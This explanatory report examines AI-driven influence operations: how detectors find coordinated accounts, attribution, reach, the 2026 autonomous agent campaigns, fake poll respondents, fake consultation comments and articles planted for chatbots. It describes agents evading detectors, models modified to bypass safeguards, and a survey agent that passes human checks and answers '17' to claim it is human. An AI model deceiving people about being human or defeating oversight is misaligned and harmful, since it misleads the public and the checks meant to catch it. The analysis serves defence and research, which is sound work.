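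Memes, hashtags and shared emotion can also set off bursts of similar posts without any organiser, according to *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior*. When Port Ellery's council published its noise study, angry opponents of the bypass might all have shared it within the hour. A detector that looks for synchronised posting would flag these people but miss two hundred agents that spread their replies over the afternoon.

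Detectors can also mistake residents whom the agents persuade for part of the campaign. Antonakaki and Ioannidis ran a second test in which all the channels were simulated. Some ordinary channels began to repeat the campaign's claims in their own words, and the detectors then flagged many of them as members of the campaign. A resident who changes sides because of Martin's arguments could lose their account.

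In that second test, the simulated channels all ran on the same model, and the typical channel looked about 40 times as coordinated as a real one before any campaign began. No detector could pick out the planted accounts. The same problem could arise in real channels if people increasingly write with the same few models and their posts start to resemble each other.

Schroeder and colleagues add that people may call opponents bots to discredit them, an accusation that is easy to make and hard to disprove. Trokhymovych and colleagues advise against using their detectors for automatic bans and want a person to review any punishment.

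### From a cluster to an operator and a sponsor

A cluster shows that some accounts belong together. To find the operator, investigators look for a mistake, such as a login, a payment, a reused name or a registered domain, that links an account to a person or company. To find the sponsor, they need evidence of an order or a payment, which platforms usually don't hold.

Anthropic began reviewing the operation behind Radio Lengo Songo after a tip from INPACT and All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates the Russian mercenary group. Anthropic traced the account to a Russian speaker in Bangui through its conversations, and the project independently confirmed who was involved. Anthropic then linked the person to Politology, the Russian influence organisation. All Eyes on Wagner had also reported that Wagner founded and funded the radio station, which was further evidence of a Russian connection.

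Many investigations end without identifying a sponsor, and a campaign that benefits a party may be the work of a supporter acting independently. Anthropic traced the Bangladeshi fake-news program to one person in Gaibandha, but found no proof that the Awami League had directed or paid for it.

Company reports signal these gaps through their wording, which is easy to read past.

| Wording | What it supports | What it leaves open |
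|---|---|---|
| Meta: "links to actors in Iran" | People in Iran took part | Whether they worked for the state |
| Meta: freelancers "likely working on behalf of Russian individuals" | The freelancers probably had Russian clients | Who the clients were and who paid them |
| Meta: "likely run on behalf of a number of distinct clients" | The operator was probably a business | The names of the clients |
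| Anthropic: "high confidence" that staff passed Claude's output to Russian state media | Strong evidence, including a post that matched Claude's text exactly | How much of the outlets' work came from Claude |

In the American intelligence agencies' published standard, "likely" means a probability of 55% to 80%, while "confidence" describes how good the evidence is. An analyst with excellent data can therefore have high confidence that something is only likely. Meta and Anthropic use these terms without giving percentages, so they may not mean the same thing by them as the agencies do, or as each other.

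Shared methods are limited evidence that two campaigns have the same operator, because a contractor can have unrelated clients. Meta noticed that the Russian organisation ANO Dialog and Doppelganger, a long-running Russian campaign, had outsourced work to the same contractor and used similar techniques to redirect readers. The US Department of Justice had already attributed some of Doppelganger's early infrastructure to ANO Dialog, which was separate evidence of a link.

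AI companies hold evidence of intent that platforms lack, and it can help identify the person behind an account. Anthropic combined public sources with technical data from one Iranian account to link it to a director-level official at the Bina Cultural Observatory. But in another case, it could not identify all the channels that published a Bangladeshi operator's stories.

Platforms and AI companies therefore need each other's evidence. Meta found the Burke Institute's accounts after OpenAI shared what it knew about the operation.

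### What a country label can establish

In November 2025, X began showing the country or region where each account was based, a small part of the evidence that platforms normally keep private. Users soon found that several popular accounts presenting themselves as patriotic Americans were labeled with countries such as Nigeria and Bangladesh.

Some of X's location labels were wrong. X warned that travel and VPNs could affect them, and it withdrew a separate field showing where an account was created because it was unreliable for older accounts. A dissident who uses a VPN for safety could appear to be lying about where they live.

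Even a correct country label reveals little about who runs an account or why. Someone in Bangladesh who posts about American politics all day may work for a foreign government or may want a share of X's advertising revenue. An account labeled as American may also be run from abroad. One Iranian network that Meta removed had connected only through American and Canadian IP addresses. Labels are most useful for catching operators who made no effort to hide and for giving someone with better data a reason to look more closely. Identity checks instead test whether a real person is behind the account.

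### Does behavioural detection still work?

Meta identified the networks in its August 2026 report through behaviour, technical indicators and connections between accounts. It considers these signals "difficult to mask entirely, even with AI". Meta removed one Iranian network even though the network had given each of its brands separate operators and devices.

Schroeder and colleagues predicted in January that swarms would get past detectors that look for suspiciously similar accounts. They also expect operators to train agents to copy the statistical patterns of real grassroots movements.

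The two positions partly concern different kinds of evidence. The prediction is mainly about patterns in what accounts post and when. The Telegram test supports it, because simple variation was enough to defeat detection based on identical text, shared links or synchronised timing. Meta can also use logins, devices and payments, which a better language model does not help disguise. Outside researchers who have only public posts therefore have more reason to worry than Meta's own investigators.

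Meta also said that it had not yet seen agents deployed at scale and that defenders' advantage would probably not last indefinitely. The following month, The New York Times reported on the agents built in Iran, China and Israel. Those campaigns were crude, so they do not show whether a careful swarm could stay hidden.

The larger weakness is that Meta can count only the networks it found. Even if it caught all of them through behaviour, the number it missed is unknown, and ten removals could mean that ten networks existed or a hundred. At least one network, in the Burke Institute case, came to Meta's attention through someone else's work, although its pages had only about 200 followers.

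Biologists face the same problem when they count fish in a lake, and their solution gives a rough idea of what better evidence would look like. Suppose Meta finds ten networks and another investigator, working separately, finds eight, four of which are also on Meta's list. Meta has then found half of the other investigator's networks. If it finds half of all networks, there are about 20:

10 × 8 / 4 = 20

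The estimate assumes that every network is equally easy to find and that the two investigators do not share tips, but neither is true in practice. Careful operators are hard for both investigators to find, so the real total would probably be higher than 20.

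## What real campaigns have done and whom they reached

An unknown number of networks remain hidden, but the exposed ones offer evidence about how much of the work agents did without people and whether the campaigns reached or changed anyone. Reach and effect were already hard to measure when people did all the work.

### The Russian campaign of 2016

Before the 2016 American presidential election, staff at the Internet Research Agency, the Russian troll farm, posed as Americans on Twitter. Eady and colleagues (2023, *Nature Communications*) surveyed a group of Americans more than once and linked their answers to their Twitter feeds. They could then check whether views changed differently among people exposed to more of the Russian posts than among people exposed to fewer.

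One percent of users accounted for 70% of exposures to the Russian posts. Exposure was concentrated among strong Republicans, many of whom needed no persuading to vote for Donald Trump. Posts from American news media and politicians far outnumbered the Russian ones. Eady and colleagues found no meaningful relationship between exposure to the Russian posts and changes in attitudes, polarisation or voting.

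The study covered one platform and did not randomly assign users to see the posts. It can't rule out a small effect, or one that came through Facebook or press coverage of the emails that Russian hackers stole from Democrats. Still, it gives reason not to judge a campaign's effect by how much it posts.

Cheaper posts wouldn't necessarily have helped the Russians, because if the accounts keep the same followers, ten times as many posts will mostly reach the same people ten times as often. An agent like Martin might do better by joining a group whose members never chose to follow him.

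### Changing what people talk about

Darren Linvill and Patrick Warren of Clemson University think votes and beliefs may be the wrong things to measure, and explain why in *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work*, an interview published by Jackson and Hendrix (2026). Their study in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* measured how far a Russian campaign known as Storm-1516 changed what people discussed on X.

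The campaign invented stories that Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, had bought luxuries, including a villa in Egypt and a Bugatti. It then used influencers to introduce each story to people who were likely to believe and repeat it. Many of the stories contained a word that almost nobody had used in connection with Zelenskyy before, such as "Cartier" or "yacht". The researchers could therefore measure what share of the posts that mentioned Zelenskyy also contained the new word, before and after a story appeared.

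Over about a year and a half, 11 invented stories accounted for an average of 8% of posts about Zelenskyy in the week after each was released. Linvill argues that this can matter even if nobody changes their mind, because policymakers may mistake what people are talking about for what they believe.

The 8% is a much better measure than a count of the campaign's own posts, but it includes posts that mock the Cartier story and posts by the campaign's influencers, because these also contain the word "Cartier". The researchers also chose well-documented stories, which may have spread further than undocumented ones. Storm-1516 spread its stories through influencers with existing audiences, so its success is not evidence of what autonomous agents can do.

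### What the Breakout Scale measures

Most investigators have no survey and no convenient keyword, so they record how far a campaign spread. Ben Nimmo devised the Breakout Scale for this purpose in 2020, in a paper for the Brookings Institution. It has six categories:

1. The content stays in one community on one platform.
2. It reaches several communities on one platform, or appears on several platforms without spreading beyond its original communities.
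3. It spreads through several communities on several platforms.
4. It crosses into other media, such as newspapers or radio.
5. Celebrities or other very prominent people repeat it.
6. It leads to a policy response or other concrete action, or includes a call for violence.

The scale mostly measures where a message spread rather than how it affected people. If the agents in Port Ellery convinced every member of the harbour's Facebook group but posted nowhere else, their campaign would be in Category One. A rumour that everyone forgot would be in Category Five if a film star had repeated it.

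Anthropic rated eight of the nine influence operations in its September 2026 report. The table shows each rating and how the operators used AI.

| Operation | How the operators used AI | Category | Where the content appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radio Lengo Songo, Central African Republic | One person turned talking points into scripts and posts | Four | Daily radio, Telegram and local news outlets |
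| Three Iranian institutions | Staff wrote plans, manuals and content | Three | Several platforms, including channels aligned with the Revolutionary Guards |
| Operation linked to UAE officials | One person used a persona with a memory file | Three | Several social media platforms |
| Fake news in Bangladesh | Scripts ran most of the pipeline | Three | Facebook, YouTube and TikTok |
| MEK-linked network | Agents shared memory files, and people reviewed the output | Two | The movement's own media and supporting accounts |
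| LKM Company | A pipeline wrote and rewrote articles | Two | Its own sites and matching accounts |
| Malaysian election platform | Software ran about 1,000 accounts and a news site | Two | Several platforms, with no spread to real communities |
| Political tweets in Kenya | One person generated batches of 50 | One | One platform, among fake accounts and local influencers |
| Russian state media | Staff wrote articles, captions and scripts | Not rated | Established state outlets |

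More automated operations did not reach more people. The highest-rated operation was one of the least automated, and its advantage was a radio station. Radio was the most widely used news source in the 38 African countries that Afrobarometer surveyed in 2024 and 2025, and only 36% of people in the region used the internet in 2025, according to figures in *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*. Agents posting on X could not have directly reached people without internet access. The operator in Bangui also got material onto the national broadcaster by offering places on a Russian training programme for journalists in exchange for airtime.

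Dark Clark and the planted articles of Bogus Bylines also reached people through existing news outlets. OpenAI rated Dark Clark Category Five and Bogus Bylines Category Four.

The middle categories are less reliable. Anthropic put the Bangladeshi operation in Category Three because matching videos appeared on three platforms, although it found no evidence that the material had reached a wider audience. It put the Malaysian platform in Category Two, also for activity on several platforms without wider spread. Both seem to belong in Category Two on Nimmo's definitions, so the difference between Categories Two and Three in this table means little.

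The scale also works poorly for a small but important audience. The operator linked to UAE officials ghost-wrote testimony about Sudan for two people to deliver to the United Nations Human Rights Council, with instructions that neither speech should mention the UAE. Anthropic describes the testimony in its overview as delivered at a live session, but writes in its account of the case that it cannot confirm whether any testimony reached its intended audience. If diplomats heard the speeches and took them for independent evidence, the speeches could matter more than everything the operation's 300 fake influencers posted.

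### AI in every network

Meta found generative AI in every influence network it described in August 2026. Less than a year earlier, it had regarded AI-made content as an occasional tactic of the best-resourced operators. Some operators now give a persona an invented biography, a profile photo and videos with the same face. For example, a network that targeted Armenia's parliamentary election kept each persona's appearance consistent across photos and videos, which would once have taken a lot of manual work.

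But a network counts as an AI user even if it used only a single generated profile photo, and in Meta's nine case studies the label predicts little about how many followers a network had. The table gives the largest follower count reported for each network, for either its Facebook Pages or its Instagram accounts.

| Origin and main targets | Accounts, Pages and Groups removed | Followers | Spending on adverts |
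|---|---|---|---|
| Israel, several countries | 1,263 | 248,000 | $100 |
| France and Spain, France and Africa | 38 | 184,200 | $21,400 |
| Iran, United States | 35 | 79,400 | None reported |
| Iran, Azerbaijan | 118 | 77,200 | None reported |
| Russia, several countries | 41 | 64,600 | $27,600 |
| Russia, Hungary | 10 | 15,200 | $1,400 |
| Iran, Nigeria and South Africa | 48 | 12,800 | None reported |
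| Ukraine and Bulgaria, Europe and the United States | 88 | 500 | None reported |
| Russia, the Burke Institute | 24 | 200 | $6,400 |

The operators of the network from Ukraine and Bulgaria used language models to write original articles, built websites for each target country and credited the articles to invented journalists. The network had about 500 followers on Instagram. The Iranian network aimed at the United States ran meme accounts and had nearly 160 times as many followers, though it ran fewer than half as many accounts.

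A follower count is only a rough measure of audience, because even real followers miss many posts. A large number of adverts can also reach almost no one. Meta's automated systems usually blocked adverts from Doppelganger, a long-running Russian campaign, before anyone saw them.

### The campaigns in the New York Times investigation

The strongest evidence of autonomy comes from an investigation by Frenkel, Tan and Volz, published in the New York Times on 18 September 2026. They traced agents built on Chinese open-weight models to state-backed groups in China and Iran and to two private firms in Israel. US officials told them that this was one of the first times such agents had handled every stage of a campaign, from creating accounts to coordinating messages. Developers had modified the models to bypass safeguards against such use, according to The Jerusalem Post's *NYT*, a summary of the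 investigation. Israelinfo's *NYT* reports that American intelligence agencies regarded the campaigns as early experiments.

One of the Israeli firms was IntelEye, a company in Tel Aviv founded by former employees of the spyware maker NSO Group. It ran about 1,000 fake accounts with agents built on DeepSeek, a Chinese model. The accounts joined political discussions before Israel's election and posted both for and against Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu.

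IntelEye confirmed that it had used DeepSeek but denied running influence campaigns. Its co-founder, Maor Sellek, told the Times that the work was defensive research into how people could misuse models with weak safeguards. Sellek said the company had bought 10,000 accounts and handed them to autonomous agents, but that only about 1,000 of the accounts worked. The agents left comments to boost engagement and were not very successful.

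This reply confirms much of the report's technical side. An operator has acknowledged giving agents control of accounts on real platforms, which is firmer evidence than an unnamed official's description. The reply also qualifies the claim about "every stage", because IntelEye bought its accounts and so did not need agents to open them.

The firm may have posted on both sides to test the technology, since a client would normally want one side to win. It may also have been trying to inflame an argument or build an audience. If it was a test, Israelis who read the comments had no way of knowing they were part of it. The Zurich researchers' experiment on Reddit raised the same problem, though they at least published a summary of their results.

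The investigation is much weaker evidence of influence. IntelEye said that nine out of ten of its accounts failed and that the ones that worked achieved little. The company had an obvious reason to play down its effect on an election, but the Times also described the campaigns in general as crude.

### Are the two Iranian networks the same?

A month before the Times investigation, Meta announced that it had removed an Iranian network aimed at the United States. The Iranian accounts in the investigation also posed as Americans, according to Walla's *צבא הבוטים החדש* (2026), an Israeli news report whose title means "The new bot army". These similarities don't establish that the two were the same network.

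| | New York Times, September 2026 | Meta, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Iran, with state backing | Iran, links to the state not specified |
| Claimed identity | Americans | American activists, students and graphic designers |
| Size | Part of a total of thousands of accounts from three countries | 4 Facebook and 31 Instagram accounts |
| Platforms | Facebook, Instagram, X and TikTok across the campaigns | Facebook and Instagram |
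| Use of AI | Agents at every stage | Some AI-made content |

The public evidence does not establish that they are the same. Iran has run many networks, and posing as Americans is a common way to reach Americans. Meta mentions activity on other platforms for six of its nine case studies, but not for this one. Its example of automated production is the "Mother-Child" operation, which is Israeli, not Iranian.

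The campaigns that Meta and the Times reported could still overlap. Meta may have removed the part of a larger campaign that was on its own platforms, and the Times may have described the whole campaign. Someone with the account names from both investigations could check this quickly.

If they do overlap, Meta may mention only some AI-made content because it can inspect posts, logins and connections between accounts, but normally can't see the software on an operator's computer. An open-weight model also leaves no records with a company that Meta could ask. An agent and a person who log in through the same American proxy server may look much alike. Intelligence agencies may have had access to the operators' own systems or communications.

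The two descriptions also differ in subject, since Meta was describing the content, which included memes, and the officials were describing who or what ran the accounts. An agent could run an account without human help and still post memes that people had made. Timing may also explain part of the difference, since Meta's report mainly covers the first half of 2026. Meta wrote that it had not yet seen agents deployed "extensively at scale", which does not rule out smaller trials.

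Meta reported the figure of 79,400 followers, and the Times described an autonomous campaign, but no one has shown that the two networks are the same. Without that link, the two investigations do not establish that an autonomous campaign had 79,400 followers.

The Iran-linked network that Meta disrupted reached people by the usual standards of covert campaigns. A Meta spokesperson described its reach as "moderate" and its engagement as "meaningful but limited", according to Axios' *Meta disrupts Iran-linked AI operation targeting politicians, journalists*. The operators used invented American personas to run meme accounts that posted anti-Republican content and messages about immigration and the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. They also tagged journalists and politicians and sent direct messages to prominent figures and news outlets, hoping to collaborate on content. All of these approaches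 failed, but a successful one would have given the operators access to a real person's audience, much as influencers did for Storm-1516.

### GoLaxy's documents and OpenAI's Chinese cases

In August 2025, two professors at Vanderbilt University described leaked documents linked to GoLaxy, a private Chinese technology company. According to Lawfare, which interviewed the Vanderbilt researchers, the documents describe a "Smart Propaganda System" that collects millions of data points a day, builds psychological profiles of people and generates personas designed to last. As described, the system would cover most stages of a campaign.

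It is less clear how much of this GoLaxy had used. Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025) reported only that Taiwan and Hong Kong appeared to be the targets of campaigns the company was developing with generative AI. The researchers discussed operations aimed at the 2020 Hong Kong protests and Taiwan's 2024 election. The Hong Kong work would predate ChatGPT by about two years, so even if GoLaxy carried it out, it is poor evidence of what the company's later AI system could do.

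Leaked documents are better evidence than an advertisement because GoLaxy did not expect outsiders to read them. But staff may write internal documents to win contracts, impress managers or describe unfinished products. Live accounts that match the personas in GoLaxy's files would be the most convincing evidence of use. The best evidence of effect would be a measured change among people who saw those accounts.

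The Diplomat's *For Beijing's Foreign Disinformation, the Era of AI-Driven Operations Has Arrived* (2025) describes the GoLaxy documents as part of a wider pattern of China-linked accounts using generative AI to write content and refine their operations. The two clusters that OpenAI reported in June 2026 are firmer evidence of AI use, because OpenAI could see what the operators asked ChatGPT to do. Their use was much simpler, consisting of requests for comments and images.

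One cluster, which OpenAI called "Data Center Bandwagon", produced social media comments and images claiming that AI data centres were raising ordinary families' electricity bills. The other, "Tech and Tariffs", attacked American tariffs. Its operators specified that images should show President Trump but not China's leader, Xi Jinping. This cluster was connected to a network of probably fake accounts that also falsely claimed that ChatGPT users' data had been compromised.

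OpenAI found no evidence that the activity had meaningfully spread beyond the operators' own accounts. OpenAI needs data centres, so it has a commercial interest in linking their critics to China, which makes its modest assessment of the campaign's reach more credible. It also acknowledged that the operators were trying to exploit concerns about energy prices that Americans already had, so the fake accounts don't show that the real objections are foreign.

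### The American midterms of November 2026

Investigators found several campaigns around the midterm elections, but much of what they published describes output, not effects.

On 20 October, the day after early voting began in Texas, a video appeared that falsely accused James Talarico, the Democratic nominee for the Senate, of misconduct. The video was linked to Russia and probably AI-generated, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*. AI tools from Google and Microsoft then repeated some of its claims, so the story could reach voters who had never seen the video.

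The security company Alethea found the Doppelganger campaign targeting elections in the United States, Israel and France. The campaign used more than 1,000 fake accounts, impersonated leading Israeli and French news outlets and spread about 150,000 posts in three days, NEWSru.co.il's *Alethea* (2026) reports. With 1,000 accounts, that is about 50 posts per account per day. Hardly any real person posts that much, so the pace looks more like an old-fashioned bot network than AI agents posing as neighbours. The total doesn't show how many voters read the posts.

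In late May, Meta saw Doppelganger resume targeting France and Germany on its platforms but stop targeting Israel. By October, the operators were impersonating Israeli news outlets. An operator that one platform no longer detects may still be active elsewhere.

X also removed a large network of Chinese bots, which DiResta (2026) discussed in early September in *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research is Good Again*. It was probably the 200,000-account network mentioned in the interview with Linvill and Warren. A network that large could fill many comment sections, but the Russian campaign of 2016 showed that thousands of posts can still reach only a small group of people.

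The Iranian meme accounts attacked Republicans, and the Russian video attacked a Democrat. To judge whether such campaigns changed an election result, an investigator would need to know who saw the material and how those people would have voted without it. Eady and colleagues published their analysis more than six years after the 2016 election, so good evidence about 2026 may take some time.

### How autonomous were they?

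In October 2026, a month after the Times investigation, Schroeder, Walulya and colleagues wrote in *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* that there was no clear evidence of fully autonomous swarms conducting influence operations at scale. Whether this contradicts the Times investigation depends largely on what counts as a swarm.

Like the earlier definition in *Science*, theirs requires the agents to have lasting identities, coordinate and adapt, but it also requires them to divide the work among themselves. They distinguish such a swarm from AI-written personas that someone manages centrally. The campaigns in the Times had many agents, and officials described them as coordinating their messages. It is less clear whether the agents learned from people's responses or divided the work among themselves. IntelEye's agents commented on posts to boost engagement, which they could have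 done without either ability.

The two accounts are compatible if the campaigns were autonomous, meaning that software carried out each stage, but were not adaptive swarms. That is the most reasonable reading of the evidence so far. IntelEye has acknowledged running accounts with agents, so the October paper should not be taken to mean that autonomous campaigns are still hypothetical.

Schroeder and colleagues expect mixed teams of people and AI to come before fully autonomous swarms. People would supply local knowledge, credibility and access to platforms, while models would supply volume, translation and varied wording. Most documented cases already look like this. The Bangui operator had a radio station, the MEK-linked network had a review committee, and Russian state media had editors and an audience. AI made each of them more productive, but the content reached people because of what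 the human operators provided.

The evidence fits DiResta's doubts about whether such campaigns move public opinion. The clearest measured effect, Storm-1516's 8% share of conversation, was on what people discussed. The clearest study of voting found no effect, but it examined a campaign that predated modern language models.

### Why exposed campaigns are a biased sample

Most of the exposed AI campaigns reached few people, if any. But investigators did not draw these cases at random, so they are not enough to conclude that AI campaigns in general rarely reach anyone.

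Suppose there are 100 campaigns, 80 with careless operators and 20 with careful ones. Four of the careless campaigns and ten of the careful ones reach a large audience, so the true success rate is 14%. If investigators catch half of the careless campaigns and a tenth of the careful ones, they will typically have 40 careless campaigns with two successes and two careful campaigns with one success. The success rate in their reports will be three out of 42, or about 7%, which is about half the true rate.

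Detection can also bias the success rate upward, because campaigns with large audiences attract attention. If 14 of 100 campaigns succeeded, and investigators caught all 14 but only half of the other 86, they would report 14 successes out of 57, or 25%. Both biases probably occur, and nobody knows which is larger.

Early removal makes the exposed campaigns look weaker than they might have become. LKM's low rating, for example, measures how far the network got before Anthropic banned it, so it is a poor guide to the network's potential. Anthropic may also miss an audience that develops later on a platform it can't observe.

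Companies then choose which cases to publish. Anthropic describes its cases as the most notable and novel ones it found, not as typical misuse. This selection probably overrepresents elaborate systems and state links, and underrepresents simple uses, such as a consultant asking a chatbot for twenty comments. Counting the published cases is therefore a poor way to estimate how common each method is.

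The United States has closed the State Department's Global Engagement Center, which tracked foreign propaganda, and Jackson and Hendrix say much of the government's capacity to monitor influence operations has been dismantled. If investigators report fewer campaigns in 2026 than in earlier election years, it may be because operators are less active or because fewer people are looking for them.

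## Effects on polls, consultations, AI answers and public trust

Most of the exposed campaigns struggled to find an audience, but some targets can be influenced without one. A fake answer to an opinion poll changes the result even if no voter reads it. Fake comments to a regulator and articles that operators publish mainly for chatbots to find don't need a public audience either. People who learn about these tactics may also start to doubt real speakers.

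The evidence for these harms varies a lot. In the table, "measured" means someone has observed the effect in the real world or in an experiment on people. "Plausible" means the method works in tests or the effect fits known cases, but nobody has observed the harm. "Conjectural" means the claim rests on argument alone.

| Possible harm | Status | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Invented polls enter polling averages and AI answers | Measured | Whether any voter acted on them |
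| AI agents shift a real political poll | Plausible | A documented case |
| Fake responses swamp a public consultation | Measured | Often, who sent them |
| Fake responses change a regulator's decision | Plausible | What the regulator would have done without them |
| AI answers repeat planted claims | Measured | How often ordinary users see them |
| Planted articles alter what a model learns | Plausible | An effect on the everyday answers of a popular chatbot |
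| Alarm about disinformation lowers trust in real news | Measured | Whether AI agents in particular cause this |
| People mistake opponents for bots | Measured | What it costs the people they accuse |
| Automated harassment silences people | Plausible | How many people it has silenced |
| Fear of bots drives people into private groups | Conjectural | Any direct evidence |

### Seventeen people in a poll of 1,600

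Online pollsters try to screen out bots and careless people with attention checks, such as an instruction to pick a particular answer. Westwood (2025) built an AI agent to test these defences in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*. For each survey, the agent received a persona with an age, education, income, home state and party, and it kept a record of its answers to keep them consistent.

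The agent passed 99.8% of 6,000 attention checks. Some researchers also set tasks that a model can do and most people can't, such as quoting the US Constitution exactly, and the agent declined 97.7% of these. When a question asked respondents to type 17 if they were human and the first five digits of pi if they were a language model, the agent typed 17 every time.

Westwood then told the agent to favour one party in its answers but report its persona's own party truthfully. Without this instruction, 38.3% of its personas chose the Republican candidate for president in 2028. That share rose to 97.3% with a pro-Republican instruction and fell to 1% with a pro-Democratic one.

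An operator would need few such respondents. Westwood analyzed seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 presidential campaign, which averaged 1,599 respondents, and calculated that 10 to 52 fake respondents could have changed which candidate was ahead. In a poll of 1,600 people, for example, a one-point lead is 16 people, so 17 extra respondents for the trailing candidate would reverse it.

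This is a limited threat because even honest polls often get such a small lead wrong. If a candidate is really one point ahead, about a third of honest polls of that size will show the opponent in front by chance. Manipulation of polling averages is more worrying, because chance errors tend to cancel out across several polls, but errors from fake respondents who all favour the same candidate don't. In Westwood's simulation, an operator got into five polls out of ten and added fewer than 30 fake respondents to each sample of 1,500. That moves each affected poll by up to two points and the average by up to one, enough to make a narrow lead look like a tie.

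### Completing a survey and getting into one

Westwood accepts that an operator's agents could enter a poll only if they had accounts and the pollster selected them, and that polls that recruit by random phone number or address are probably immune.

In *Reply to Westwood* (2026), Rothschild, Barari and colleagues mainly object that Westwood showed an agent can complete a survey when given the link, which is far from showing that it can join a panel, build up a history there and take part repeatedly without anyone noticing. They also complain that Westwood withheld the agent's code. Pollsters have made similar replies. Verasight's *Solving the “existential threat of large language models to online survey research”* (2025) says the firm asks for a mobile number from a major American carrier and compares respondents' details with public records.

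Many of these critics have a commercial interest. Andrew Gordon, one of the researchers behind the reply, works for Prolific, which supplies participants for online studies, and David Rothschild used to advise the company. But in *The right safeguards can protect public opinion polls from AI pollution*, Gordon points out a real flaw in the agent's disguise. It knew roughly 75% of state capitals, far more than most people do.

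Prolific says its checker identified all 125 surveys that AI agents completed in a test and flagged none of the human ones. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data*, Westwood replied that nobody outside the company can verify this because Prolific hasn't released the checker. Westwood is also withholding the tool that Prolific would need to test his claim.

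Prolific also funded a study that used the checker on live surveys. Fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 suppliers probably came from a machine, compared with around 16% of 400 responses from a thirteenth, Amazon's Mechanical Turk. The flagged responses were of poor quality, which suggests old-fashioned scripted bots. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* describes how the psychologist Leib Litman traced some apparent bot activity to people abroad with weak English who fill in surveys for money.

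Real participants can also ask a chatbot for help. In *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers with 712,930 of their submissions. Most workers had used ChatGPT on a study at least once, but it helped with only 1% of submissions, and 5% of the workers accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions. The true rate could be higher, because the study didn't cover other chatbots, or lower, because all its participants used ChatGPT at least weekly.

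Sehgal and colleagues also found that researchers paid for 99.6% of the AI-assisted submissions, including all 60 with a payment decision where the instructions had visibly banned AI. Rejection by researchers therefore doesn't explain the low rate of misuse.

Agents may also be harder to spot than Prolific's test implies. *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* (2026) found that existing methods were barely better than chance at recognising surveys that an agent had completed in character. A new method that looked for patterns across all of a respondent's answers raised the average AUC from 0.61 to 0.75, which would still leave many mistakes. A platform that records device data and mouse movements has more evidence to use.

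Nobody has documented a political poll that AI agents shifted. Inventing a poll is easier than shifting one. The Axios journalist Neal Rothschild (2026) reported in *Synthetic everything is warping America* that a polling firm confessed in August 2026 to faking results in two prominent American races. In October a second firm, Wedgewood Polls, admitted that most of its releases had no real data behind them. By then The New York Times and several other publishers of polling averages had picked up its numbers. Both firms described their work as a social experiment, as did the owner of the agent MJ Rathbun.

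### Public comments that the public didn't write

Governments often invite comments from anyone before they make a rule. In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission received more than 22 million comments on repealing net neutrality, the rules that made internet providers treat all traffic equally. The New York Attorney General's report *Fake Comments* (2021) found that nearly 18 million of them were fake. The fake comments were produced without modern language models. Broadband companies had funded a campaign for repeal that produced about 8.5 million, many in the names of real people who had never agreed. A 19-year-old student who opposed repeal had used software to send 7.7 million comments under invented names.

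A more recent case may have involved AI. In June 2025, the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air pollution for 17 million people in Southern California, considered rules to phase out gas-powered appliances. A Los Angeles Times investigation, reprinted by Government Technology, reported that more than 20,000 of the comments against the rules came through CiviClick, a company that advertises an "AI-powered" advocacy platform. A public affairs consultant with industry ties had hired CiviClick. Canary Media's *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules* reports that the board rejected the rules by seven votes to five.

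It is still unclear how many of the comments were fake. Of five people who answered questions about comments in their names, three said they knew nothing about them. A Sierra Club campaigner reached four more, who all said they hadn't sent any. Nine people can't represent 20,000, and those with a grievance may have been the most likely to reply. CiviClick denies sending emails without consent or using AI to fabricate messages. Without the senders' consent, this would be a repeat of the 2017 fraud rather than a letter-writing campaign with better software. In March 2026, California lawmakers asked the state's attorney general to investigate, according to the Sierra Club's *California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign* (2026).

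It is also unclear whether the comments changed the outcome. The margin was only two votes, so a small influence could have been enough. But board members had other reasons to vote as they did, and the comments may only have given them a public justification.

In October 2023 the British government consulted the public on smoking and youth vaping and received 118,756 responses. The health department classed 90,835 of them, or 76%, as the work of bots. The University of Bath's *Study documents attempt at large-scale bot interference in a public health consultation* (2026) reports that nearly all of these targeted a single proposal, to restrict disposable vapes.

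| | Opposed restrictions | Supported restrictions |
|---|---|---|
| All responses, if the department had counted them | 81.3% | Under 19% |
| Valid responses only | About 20% | 79.6% |

The interference is well documented, but it did not stop the ban. The department removed the fake submissions before deciding, and its published response to the consultation counts only the "nearly 28,000" that were left.

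There is little evidence for The Guardian's claim that AI bots sent the fake responses. Bot Mutiny's *UK Disposable Vapes Consultation* (2026) notes that the responses contained multiple-choice answers but no written text. The department said that such responses often came in large numbers from a few internet addresses, and that they didn't follow the path a person would take through the form. A simple script could have done this. The researchers, Nason Maani and Anna Gilmore, could not check the department's classification or find out who was responsible.

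An AI agent could fill in the same form page by page, as Westwood's did, and write a different paragraph each time about a grandmother who gave up smoking. This would make the signs that exposed the British bots much weaker. Maani told the Guardian that "what we can't catch, we don't know about", which is true but isn't evidence of how many campaigns go undetected.

Consultations have some protection against manufactured agreement because officials are supposed to weigh arguments rather than count responses. Officials are also used to organised campaigns. When Britain consulted on plain packaging for cigarettes, 665,989 of the 668,433 responses came from campaigns. An official who reads for new arguments has little reason to care how often an old one is repeated. The danger is greatest when politicians or newspapers quote the number of responses.

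### Writing for chatbots

Articles that almost nobody reads can still affect what chatbots tell people, and they can do so by two routes.

One way influence operations can affect AI answers is through training data. Developers collect enormous numbers of web pages, often from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. Software extracts the text, discards pages that look poor in quality and feeds the rest to the model. If many of the remaining pages repeat a claim, the model becomes more likely to produce it. The claim can stay in the model until the developer retrains it.

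The other is search. Many chatbots search the web when a user asks a question and summarise some of the pages they find. A false story can enter an answer this way within hours of publication, and it can disappear just as fast if the search engine stops listing the page.

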